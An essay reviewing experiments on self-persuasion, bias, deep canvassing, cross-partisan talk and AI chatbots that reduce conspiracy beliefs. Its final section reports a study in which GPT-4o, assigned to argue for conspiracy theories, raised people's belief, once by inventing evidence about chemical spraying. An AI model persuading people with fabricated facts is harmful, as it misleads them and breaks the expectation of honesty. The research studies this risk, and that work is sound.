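Suppose Leo remarks that his father should perhaps sell his house. He can think of three reasons for selling and three against. His sister is appalled and demands that he explain himself. By the end of the evening he has thought of four more reasons for selling and only one more against, because he was looking for reasons to sell. Unless he corrects for this one-sided search, he will have persuaded himself that selling is a much better idea than it seemed before the argument, although his sister has said nothing in its favor. If she had asked him why his father might stay, he could easily have ended up with more reasons against selling than for it.

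In ordinary life, people mostly defend what they already believe, so it is hard to tell whether defending a position strengthens the belief. Debating competitions get around this by assigning sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. After learning their topic, the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate began, they estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and could win money for accuracy. Each statement, if true, would help one side. In a debate about free movement within the European Union, for example, one statement concerned how many people in Britain saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone.

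The debaters also estimated the chance that teams supporting the motion would win most of the debates on the same topic in other rooms. This estimate measured how strong they thought the case for the motion was, regardless of their own skill.

After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters were 7 percentage points more likely to believe facts that supported the motion if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. Confidence about the debates in other rooms differed by 6 points between the two sides. After the debaters had listened to able opponents for an hour, the gap in factual beliefs was 5 points, a decrease that could be due to chance, and the gap in confidence had not shrunk.

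In the two online tournaments, the average number of arguments debaters could name for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5, so they had not ignored their opponents. The debates also reduced political disagreement about facts. Beforehand, debaters were about 5 points more likely to believe facts supporting the motion if the motion fitted their politics, and afterward only about 1 point. Many of them had been arguing against their own politics. An hour of argument therefore seems to have weakened the political disagreement, which they were not there to defend, but left the disagreement between the two sides of the debate mostly intact.

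Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros for some questions and found no clear difference, so the debaters were probably not just giving answers that suited their side. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs as less experienced ones, but just as much in their confidence. Debaters whose beliefs fit their assigned side also received higher scores from the judges. This agrees with the theory that people deceive themselves because it helps them persuade others.

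Lawyers' predictions also favor their own side, but lawyers choose whom to work for. Spamann (2024) assigned law students at random to represent one side in a mock appeal. More than half of the students representing the petitioner, the party bringing the appeal, predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those representing the other party. Before predicting, some students were reminded that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but the reminder made no detectable difference.

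#### When the two sides have to settle

This bias costs people money when they need to reach an agreement. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of participants negotiated over a real accident case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both participants read the same 27 pages of testimony and guessed what a judge had awarded. If they couldn't settle within half an hour, the judge's award of $30,560 applied, and legal fees reduced what each of them kept.

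Some participants learned which party they represented before reading the testimony, and others learned it afterward. Pairs who knew their roles while reading disagreed about the judge's award by about $25,000 more than the other pairs and failed to settle more often. According to Autor's lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the reasoning behind the design is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Learning one's side early had a similar effect in Little and Nunnari's writing task.

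*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and again found that settlement was less common when participants knew their roles early. The effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian comparison of the two studies favored the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success, partly because the participants who settled less often were those who had weighed the legal arguments in their own favor. The direction of the result is more secure than its size. The debating study also suggests this, since its effects were only about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory experiments.

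Self-persuasion makes people less accurate, even when they would earn money for being right, and too confident in their own case. In bargaining, it damages relations by leading to disputes that cost both sides money. Its effect on later reasoning is less clear, because the debaters came away knowing more of the other side's arguments.

The evidence that this harm lasts is better than the evidence for lasting harm from insults or hostile settings, though it covers only a day or so. At the online tournaments, about 80% of the gap in factual beliefs remained on the second day, after the debaters had argued about other topics. Other results suggest that the bias weakens. Spamann's students were less biased if they had received their roles five days before the argument rather than half an hour before. In the wage negotiations in Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness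 and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992), the bias was milder after bargaining than before. But unlike a debater, who drops his side when the tournament ends, someone with an entrenched position may defend it again the following week.

In these experiments, researchers assigned sides to people who often had no strong opinion. A person who has defended a view for twenty years has probably already thought of his best arguments, so asking him to justify it again may add little. It could also make him rehearse those arguments just when he might have begun to doubt them. The experiments don't show which is more common.

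#### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

If people persuade themselves by looking only for arguments on their own side, looking for arguments on the other side should reduce the effect. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the accident case to 98 business students, who all knew their roles before reading it. About half of the pairs also had to write down the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

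| | Pairs who listed no weaknesses | Pairs who listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between their predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

This is a large effect from a single written exercise, but the percentages represent only nine failed negotiations against one. The instructions also told students that disputants are often surprised when the judge's ruling is worse than they expected, and some may have taken this as a hint to lower their predictions. Even so, the result suggests that what a person has to do in an argument matters as much as whether there is one. Leo's sister might have done better to ask him what worried him about selling.

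### Calling someone biased

People who can't persuade an opponent often conclude that he is biased, and sometimes they tell him so. This rarely works, because people tend to miss their own bias, though they recognize bias in others and even overestimate it. Psychologists call this the *bias blind spot*, and Pronin's *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* reviews the evidence for it.

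People overlook their own bias partly because they want to think well of themselves, but Pronin identifies two other causes. People look for bias by examining their own thoughts, but bias usually works unconsciously, so they don't find it there. They are also convinced that they see the world as it is, so they assume that anyone who sees it differently has a distorted view.

Maya and Tom disagreed about whether banning phones had improved grades at their town's schools. Suppose Tom tells Maya that she believes in the ban only because she wants it to work. Maya looks for such a wish and doesn't find one. She also remembers that she lowered her estimate when the study came out. So she decides that Tom is being unfair and begins to wonder what he has against the ban. His remark would have had the same effect if she had been biased, because she still would not have noticed the wish.

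In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, Kennedy and Pronin (2008) found that people see those who disagree with them as biased, and that this perception helps explain why they treat opponents aggressively. To test whether the perception causes conflict, they prompted some participants to see an adversary as biased, and those participants responded with more conflict. Kennedy and Pronin describe a spiral in which each person thinks the other is biased and acts accordingly, and the other takes these actions as further evidence of bias.

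These findings concern how people treat an opponent they consider biased, not what the opponent ends up believing, so the harm they show is mainly to relations between the two sides. An accusation of bias may well harden the opponent's beliefs too, since it creates the kind of hostility that made Kim's participants resist unwelcome evidence, but that conclusion combines experiments on different people and topics. If the spiral works as described, the damage could outlast the original argument, because each round gives both people new grounds for suspicion. The separate experiments support the steps of the spiral but don't show how long real quarrels continue this way.

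#### Does it help to know about biases?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, argued in 2007 that teaching people about bias can make their reasoning worse. Someone who has learned about overconfidence can dismiss an expert as overconfident, and someone who has learned about confirmation bias can dismiss a study as a product of it. If they never apply these ideas to their own thinking, they have only gained more ways to reject arguments they dislike.

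There is good evidence that warning people about a bias does not reduce it. Babcock and colleagues report that they told some negotiators about the bias in favor of one's own case. These negotiators expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. The warning made no difference to how biased they were or how often they settled. In earlier research, telling people about a bias or advising them to try harder also failed to reduce it, and the reminder to Spamann's law students was useless too.

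The warning didn't make the negotiators less biased, but it didn't make them more biased either, as it should have if knowing about bias had given them better excuses. Yudkowsky's argument would also be stronger if skilled reasoners were generally more biased than others, but most attempts to repeat the main experiment behind that idea have failed. A short warning is a weak test of his argument, though, because he was concerned with people who know a lot about biases and use that knowledge in arguments. A better test would be to teach a randomly chosen group about biases for several weeks, then compare how often they and an untaught group reject sound arguments against their own views.

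If the claim is right, a person would reason less well about a subject later, and the damage could last as long as he remembered what he had learned. For now there is better evidence for a different danger. People who learn about bias readily expect it in their opponents, and Kennedy and Pronin's experiments suggest that they will then treat those opponents worse.

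## Conversations between people who disagree

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers showed people a message they couldn't reply to. In a conversation, both people can ask questions and respond, so an argument can succeed or fail in ways that a one-way message can't.

In the village example, a leaflet could only repeat the test kit's result to the neighbor who distrusted the kit. A visitor could ask about his doubts and offer a different test. If he knew that iron in the local water sets off the kit, he could tell her, and she might be the one who had to change her mind.

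Both people in a conversation can also lose face. Unlike someone changing an answer in an online survey, a person who concedes a point in conversation does it in front of whoever made the point. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, give three reasons why conceding can hurt: it means admitting a mistake, it may threaten an opinion that supports a person's self-respect, and it can make people feel easy to manipulate. A tactful partner can make conceding hurt less by letting the other person reach the conclusion herself.

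### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to argue with each other. Listeners learn a great deal from others but have to guard against false information, so they judge how far to trust the speaker and check whether the claim fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust enough can still convince them by starting from something they accept and showing that rejecting the conclusion would be inconsistent with it.

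If the theory is right, people should be lazy about their own reasons and demanding about other people's. Someone who wants to convince a listener needs arguments for his own side, but he need not improve them until the listener objects. The listener risks believing something false, so she should examine them carefully. Looking for reasons on only one side is a fault in a person thinking alone, but in a conversation the other person can supply the reasons for the other side.

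Some of the evidence fits this well. In early studies, people gave shallow reasons for their views on questions such as why children fail at school and rarely thought of counterarguments, but the experimenters never challenged them. When other researchers presented mock jurors with a verdict different from their own, nearly all the jurors found arguments against it. People can also recognize a good argument for something they may not want. In an experiment on a proposed university exam, the students who would have to take it were much more influenced by strong arguments for it than by weak ones.

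### Groups solving logic problems

The most striking evidence comes from a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back.

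About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but Mercier and Sperber report that the figure reached 80% in groups. In experiments of this type, people usually try the problems alone, then in a group of four or five, and then alone again, so researchers can see whether participants have understood the answer or just gone along with it.

The simplest explanation, that one person sees the answer and convinces the rest, can account for only part of the improvement. If each person has a 10% chance of solving the puzzle alone, only 41% of groups of five would include someone who solves it (1 − 0.9⁵). Discussion must therefore have helped other groups find an answer that none of their members had at the start. Mercier and Sperber cite research in which several people were each partly right and the group kept the correct parts.

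In transcripts of the discussions, most participants changed their answer only after someone had convinced them that it was wrong, which counts against the idea that people just follow whoever seems cleverest. People don't simply try harder in groups, either. Groups usually achieve less than their members' abilities would suggest, and paying people generally doesn't improve their reasoning.

The card puzzle is a favorable case for discussion, though, because one person can prove the answer to another and nobody starts with a long-held belief about it. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that results for group tasks generally are very mixed. In the debating tournaments described earlier, neither side could prove its case, and most of the gap between the two sides remained after an hour of debate against able opponents.

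Discussion can also strengthen a view that everyone in the group already holds, because each person contributes another reason for it and nobody looks for the flaws. Mercier and Sperber think this happens mainly when people have to discuss something they agree about, as members of a jury or committee sometimes do. When members disagree, their opinions often move closer together.

The results don't prove the evolutionary theory either. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but he thinks people then came to use it for reflection and important decisions. If so, people may be able to criticize their own reasons without an opponent. The negotiators who listed the weaknesses in their own case seem to have done this, and they settled far more often than the others.

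### Deep canvassing

Political canvassers who knock on doors and argue for their side rarely change opinions for long. Since the 2010s, some activists have tried a longer kind of conversation, called deep canvassing, on subjects where attitudes seem hard to move. Kalla and Broockman describe the steps:

1. The canvasser asks for the voter's opinion on a policy and what considerations she sees on each side.
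2. They exchange stories. In conversations about immigration, the canvasser talks about an immigrant he knows, or about himself if he is one. He asks the voter about a time when someone showed her compassion when she really needed it.
3. He listens without criticizing her, even if she says something hostile, and asks questions that encourage her to draw her own conclusions from the stories.
4. He responds to common misconceptions and explains why he supports the policy.
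5. He asks whether the conversation has changed her mind, and why.

The method takes about ten minutes. An early study of it, published in *Science* in 2014, reported that a short conversation could have a lasting effect on people's opinions about gay marriage. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts how Kalla and Broockman tried to repeat the findings and uncovered problems with the study. The journal retracted it within months, after its first author admitted to falsifying some of the details.

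The two then ran a real experiment with 501 voters in South Florida and found that these conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The effect was 0.16 standard deviations. They later ran three larger experiments, in which canvassers reached 6,869 voters. In each one, a comparison group had a short conversation about an unrelated subject, and the voters answered surveys that did not mention the canvassing.

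| Subject and setting | What the conversation included | Effect, in standard deviations | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized immigrants, at the door | Stories and arguments | 0.08 | 3 to 6 months later |
| Unauthorized immigrants, at the door | Arguments only | 0.02, which could be chance | 3 to 6 months later |
| Transgender people, at the door | Personal stories, a story on video and arguments | 0.08 | 1 month later |
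| Transgender people, at the door | A story on video and arguments | 0.08 | 1 month later |
| Transgender people, by phone | Personal stories and arguments | 0.04 | 1 month later |

An effect of 0.08 is small. It means a typical voter in the canvassed group ended up more favorable than about 53% of the comparison group. In the immigration experiment, the average share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. These figures include voters who opened the door but soon ended the conversation. Among voters who at least began the conversation, the estimated effect was 0.12.

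The effect lasted unusually well. It was still present in the final immigration survey, about four and a half months after the average visit, although President Trump had by then repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border. In the transgender experiments, the researchers showed everyone an opposing advertisement partway through the surveys, and the effect was much the same afterward.

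The method doesn't always work. The version with arguments alone had no detectable effect, and a canvass in Los Angeles that tried to increase support for legal abortion also failed. The later door-to-door experiments had only half the effect of the one in South Florida, perhaps because the organizations that ran them had less experience. Kalla and Broockman don't know whether the method would work on a subject like climate change, where people have fewer personal stories to tell.

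It is also hard to say whether deep canvassing makes anyone more accurate, because the surveys mostly asked how people felt about a group and which policies they supported, and those questions have no agreed answers. One person's story is weak evidence about a whole group, especially if the teller picked it to persuade. A canvasser on the other side could tell a true story about an immigrant who committed a crime. The conversations that offered only arguments and corrections, which come closest to giving people evidence, were the ones that failed. Kalla and Broockman accept that the effects might cancel out if both sides used the method, but suggest that people might still become more tolerant of their opponents.

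### Does it help to listen?

The successful conversations combined stories with attentive, nonjudgmental listening, so these experiments couldn't show how much the listening contributed. *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately in a field experiment with 1,485 Americans. Professional canvassers talked with each participant by video for about ten minutes. According to Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, the topic was whether unauthorized immigrants should get the lower tuition that states charge their own residents.

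The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practiced high-quality listening while the participant talked. The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions about policy, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. Listening made participants think better of the canvasser and consider the subject more carefully, but it didn't make the canvasser more persuasive.

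This result is surprising because scholars and campaigners had widely assumed that people must feel heard before they will change their minds. It agrees with the earlier experiment in which a video about a stranger worked about as well as an exchange of personal stories. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, also credit "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group.

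Listening may still matter in ways this experiment couldn't detect. Its participants had agreed to a video conversation with a stranger. A voter at her front door can end the conversation whenever she likes, and she may stay longer with a canvasser who listens. Sneering at a voter also differs from listening less attentively, and the experiments on hostile tone suggest that contempt can undo the effect of a good argument. If listening makes people think better of the person they disagree with, it helps relations between them even when neither changes their mind.

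### Talking to a supporter of the other party

Unlike canvassers, ordinary supporters of opposing parties have no training or script when they talk to each other. The usual hope is that talking will make them dislike each other's side less. Political scientists call this dislike *affective polarization*. They often measure it by asking people to rate how warmly they feel toward each party, from 0 to 100, and subtracting one rating from the other.

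Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls. In their first study, every pair talked about their idea of a perfect day. Half knew that their partner supported the other party, and the rest did not. Among those who knew, dislike of the other side fell by enough to reverse about two decades of growth in American affective polarization, but the improvement had faded three months later.

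A second study added conversations about why participants liked their own party or disliked the other one. These conversations neither reduced nor increased dislike, so the experiment gives evidence that political topics can remove the benefit of a friendly conversation, but not that they do harm. The conversations in both studies did little to change attitudes toward democracy, such as support for democratic norms or willingness to vote across party lines.

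According to the abstract of *The role of topic choice in cross-partisan conversations*, recent studies conflict on whether confronting disagreement or avoiding it works better. The question is hard to study partly because an opponent's party and opinions usually go together. If a Democrat has an unpleasant conversation about gun control with a Republican, it is hard to know whether she was reacting to his party or to their disagreement.

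#### An opponent who agrees

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, separated party from opinion by using an AI chatbot that could be given any combination of the two. (This is not the Kim who studied hostile settings.) The 1,983 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. They then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot that spoke as a supporter of one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them.

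The table compares three of the combinations with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them. Before the conversation, participants felt on average 47.5 points warmer toward their own party than toward the other.

| Chatbot | Change in that gap | Change in satisfaction with the conversation (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 points | −0.8 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 points | −0.3 |
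| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 points | −0.7 |

The opponent who agreed had the largest effect. Participants felt 4.3 points warmer toward the other party and thought its supporters' views on the issue were much closer to their own. The ally who disagreed reduced the gap mainly by making people feel cooler toward their own party, which is less clearly an improvement in relations between the two sides. The opponent who disagreed seemed to help too, but this effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly recognized the chatbot's position. The researchers had also instructed the chatbot to stay civil, and a human opponent may not.

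Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's expectations. A Democrat already assumes that a Republican will disagree with her about guns, so she learns little about Republicans when he does, and more when he agrees. This would also explain why conversations about a perfect day worked and conversations about the parties' faults did not. But it is hard for people who actually disagree to apply, since they can surprise each other this way only if they find something else they agree on.

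None of the conversations made participants' own positions noticeably more moderate or more extreme. When 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, almost all the differences had gone, except that people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw a wider gap between their own views and their party's.

These effects seem to fade faster than those of deep canvassing. Santoro and Broockman suggest that a chat between strangers gives people little new information to think through, and that people then return to the surroundings where they learned to dislike the other party. Canvassers, by contrast, ask voters to work out what the stories imply and to say aloud whether they have changed their minds. No experiment has shown that this difference is the reason, and the studies differ in many other ways.

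### The people who refuse to talk

Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable with each other, but not with people who never took part. For their immigration experiment, Kalla and Broockman wrote to 217,600 registered voters. Fewer than 4% answered the first survey, and canvassers found 2,374 people at home. About 30% of those assigned to the full conversation did not finish it. The researchers adjusted their results to match the wider population of voters, which usually made the estimated effects slightly larger. But adjusting for characteristics such as age and race can't show how people who ignored the letter would have reacted to the visit.

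Santoro and Broockman's first study began with 7,756 people who completed a screening survey and ended with 478 who started a conversation. Many dropped out for reasons unrelated to politics, since both partners had to be online at the same time with working video. Still, the study included only people who had said they were interested. Kim and colleagues lost few participants after their experiment began, but they recruited them through an online research platform, and they doubt that people with entrenched beliefs about their opponents would seek out a chatbot like the ones they tested. Even their volunteers were less willing to have another political conversation after talking with any chatbot except the one that played an ally and agreed with them.

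Whether results from volunteers apply to people who refuse these conversations depends on why they refuse. Tripodi, in *Bridging the divide*, describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans discussed political facts by video. They preferred partners who shared their views, because they expected to feel uncomfortable with the others or didn't trust them, yet conversations across party lines brought benefits they hadn't expected. If most people who refuse do so because they wrongly expect a bad time, they might respond much as the volunteers did if persuaded to try. *Breaking the Bubble*, a field experiment in Brazil, investigates whether such expectations are accurate and how the effect of a conversation depends on who chooses to have it. But some people refuse because they are certain that the other side has nothing to teach them, and experiments on volunteers provide the least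 evidence about how a conversation would affect them.

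## Long exchanges with an AI that answers each objection

Someone who has read about a conspiracy theory for years usually knows more about it than the friend who tries to talk them out of it. When they bring up a witness or a strange photograph that the friend has never heard of, the friend has no answer. Believers in the same theory also have different reasons for it, so a leaflet written for all of them may not address the reasons that matter to a particular believer. Such attempts may fail because nobody has ever given believers a good answer to their own reasons, though it can look as if they resist evidence because they want the theory to be true.

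Suppose Nadia and Owen both think it 67% likely that a chemical company and a regulator covered up a leak. Before hearing any evidence, both would have said 20%. Nadia has three separate reasons, and each doubles her odds. Owen has only one such reason, but he hates the company, and his wish to see it disgraced multiplies his odds by four. A leaflet that refutes one of Nadia's reasons lowers her to 50%, and a conversation that refutes all three lowers her to 20%. A conversation that refutes Owen's only reason lowers him to 50%, where he stays because he still wants to see the company disgraced.

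Few people could hold a conversation like that about every theory a stranger might name, but an AI language model can, so researchers have tried it with thousands of believers.

### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) ran two experiments with Americans to test their suspicion that earlier attempts to persuade believers in conspiracy theories had used evidence that was too general. Many psychologists think instead that these theories satisfy a need, such as a need for control, certainty or feeling unique, which would mean that facts make little difference to believers.

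Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher. They randomly assigned about 60% of them to discuss the theory with the model. It could see their reasons and rating, and it tried to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The others talked with it about an unrelated subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, but the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. Afterward, participants rated the same sentence again.

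In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who had discussed their theory and by 1% among the others, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%, a difference of 12.3 points. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the difference would have been 12.7 points.

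The researchers also give these differences as 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.16 for other attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs. The first two figures are so large partly because everyone in the analysis had started in the upper half of the scale. Their ratings varied less than the general public's would, and dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger number. The change in points is easier to interpret. Someone who started at 80 and moved by the average amount ended at about 64, less sure of the theory but still inclined to believe it. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the others.

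The conversations also affected people with entrenched positions, though less. Among participants who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, the estimated effect was 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). Among participants who believed nearly all of 15 well-known conspiracy theories, it was about 9 points.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Belief did not fall among the 1.2% of participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on mind control. That group is too small to show that the model can reliably tell true theories from false ones.

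One participant wrote that it was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense". We would expect this from someone who had never heard a good answer, although the rest of the comment doesn't make clear whether the participant had stopped believing in the Illuminati.

### Errors in the published data

The article, published in *Science*, won a major prize from the journal's publisher in February 2026. Four months later, *Science* attached an expression of concern to it, a notice journals use to warn readers about possible problems while they look into them. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed the notice among the news of the week ending June 13.

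Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that problems with the public data had made some of the published numbers hard to reproduce. The researchers found two errors. Their analysis had excluded participants by slightly different rules from those described in the article, and a mistake in merging computer code had added rows to the public data that did not belong. They sent *Science* a corrected analysis and said that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

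The researchers added corrected files to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, on September 29, 2026. The corrected samples total 2,094 people, down from 2,190 in the original manuscript, with 748 in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The archive's summary still describes a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. *Science* does not appear to have published the correction by early December 2026. The more detailed figures above come from the original manuscript, so some may change slightly.

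Dropping about 4% of the participants could hardly create or remove a difference of 12 points or more between two large random groups. Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. He adds that journals should rerun the analysis from the researchers' data and code before publishing an article, which might have caught these errors.

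### What makes the conversations work

A conversation with an AI differs from a leaflet in more than its facts. The AI is polite and patient, and conceding a point to it is less embarrassing than conceding one to a rival. *Just the facts* describes an experiment in which 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation. Most of the changes made little difference. The conversations still worked when the researchers told people that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, and when the AI gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade. They failed only when the AI tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence.

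Eight groups of equal size would have had about 160 people each, so the researchers could have missed a small effect in that version. An AI that never mentions evidence may also seem evasive. But participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly mentioned the AI's rational, evidence-based approach, which also suggests that the evidence mattered.

People might also accept the facts because they come from a machine, which seems impartial. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people by varying whether the conversation partner seemed to be human. The conversations reduced belief even when people thought they were talking to a person. A separate Dutch and German team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), goes further in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluding that chatbots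 succeed despite seeming artificial.

Trust in the source still affects persuasion, as it would for an honest reasoner. In the 2024 experiments, people who had more trust in AI and public institutions changed their beliefs more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who saw a model as politically biased found it less persuasive. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

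Some conspiracy theories accuse a group that the believer already dislikes, much as Owen dislikes the company. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed such a theory. Those who discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up believing it substantially less than people in two comparison groups. Participants who had viewed Jews unfavorably also came to view them more favorably. For some of them, the theory was apparently one of the reasons for their dislike, because refuting it should not have reduced the dislike if the dislike had only been a cause of the belief.

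Conversations with an AI can also weaken beliefs tied to party loyalty. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. An AI that checked their specific claims reduced their confidence more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Adapting the arguments to each person's values as well as their claims made no clear difference. Confidence fell most among the people who had been surest of the fraud, although theirs also had the most room to fall.

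Facts may not be the only thing that changes minds. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that asks believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and people who talked with it were less convinced afterward. A question can lead someone to notice that one of their own reasons is weak, which mere encouragement to change their mind can't do. This may explain why the chatbot reduced belief when persuasion without counterevidence failed.

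### When little is known yet

Researchers have had decades to answer theories about the moon landing, but there may be almost no evidence with which to answer theories about a shocking event that has just happened. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran one experiment within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another about a week after the murder of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analyzed data from 472 people who suspected a conspiracy in the first case and 1,042 in the second. Some discussed their suspicions with an AI, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked with the AI about something else.

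In both experiments, the conversation with the AI reduced people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points compared with the unrelated conversation. Compared with the list of facts, it reduced belief by 5.6 points in the first experiment and 6.5 in the second, which suggests that the list alone had very little effect. People may need someone to show them how a fact bears on their own suspicion. But the conversation also required more of them than reading a list did, so we can't conclude from these experiments that answering their particular reasons caused the larger drop.

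When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI relied on facts less than it did in conversations about older theories. It more often said it was too early to know, recommended reliable sources, or asked people what evidence would change their minds. After Kirk's murder, when more was known, it argued much as it had about older theories.

These people's confidence came to fit the evidence better, because they had been fairly sure of a secret plan that nobody had good evidence for and were now less sure. It is less clear that they became more accurate, since investigators were still working and might still have found a conspiracy. In the Trump experiment, the conversation didn't make people trust the official explanation more, which is reasonable because there hardly was one yet.

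Costello and colleagues also tested whether the conversations changed how people judged later events, with mixed results. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught a gunman hiding on Trump's property. Participants who had discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds, compared with other participants, of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. But discussing Kirk's murder made no detectable difference to what people believed about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later. Those participants believed other popular conspiracy theories slightly less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to answer.

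### When the AI argues for the theory

In all of these experiments, the AI argued for what the researchers believed to be true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the AI's success depended on this. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. An automated check rated about 91% of the theories false.

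The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the third, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3, accurate statements only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

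In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief in the conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered belief. People in the first experiment also rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against, and said they had learned more from them. However, very large changes were more common when the AI argued against a theory, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points toward its position, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

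One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government controls people's behavior by spraying chemicals from aircraft. This participant's belief in the theory started at 49, rose to 99 after the AI argued for it with invented evidence, and fell to 10 after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Most people moved much less, but the correction in the first experiment also left participants, on average, about 6 points below where they had started. The participant who reached 99 was open to argument at every stage and was badly misled halfway through.

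An AI can therefore change a person's mind without helping them. Someone who can't check facts during a conversation has to judge them by how they sound and how much they trust the source. If they trust the AI and it offers a dozen apparent facts in support of a false claim, it may be reasonable for them to believe the claim more, even though this takes them further from the truth. The experiments in which AI reduced conspiracy beliefs had good results largely because the model's statements were accurate, which the participants couldn't control.

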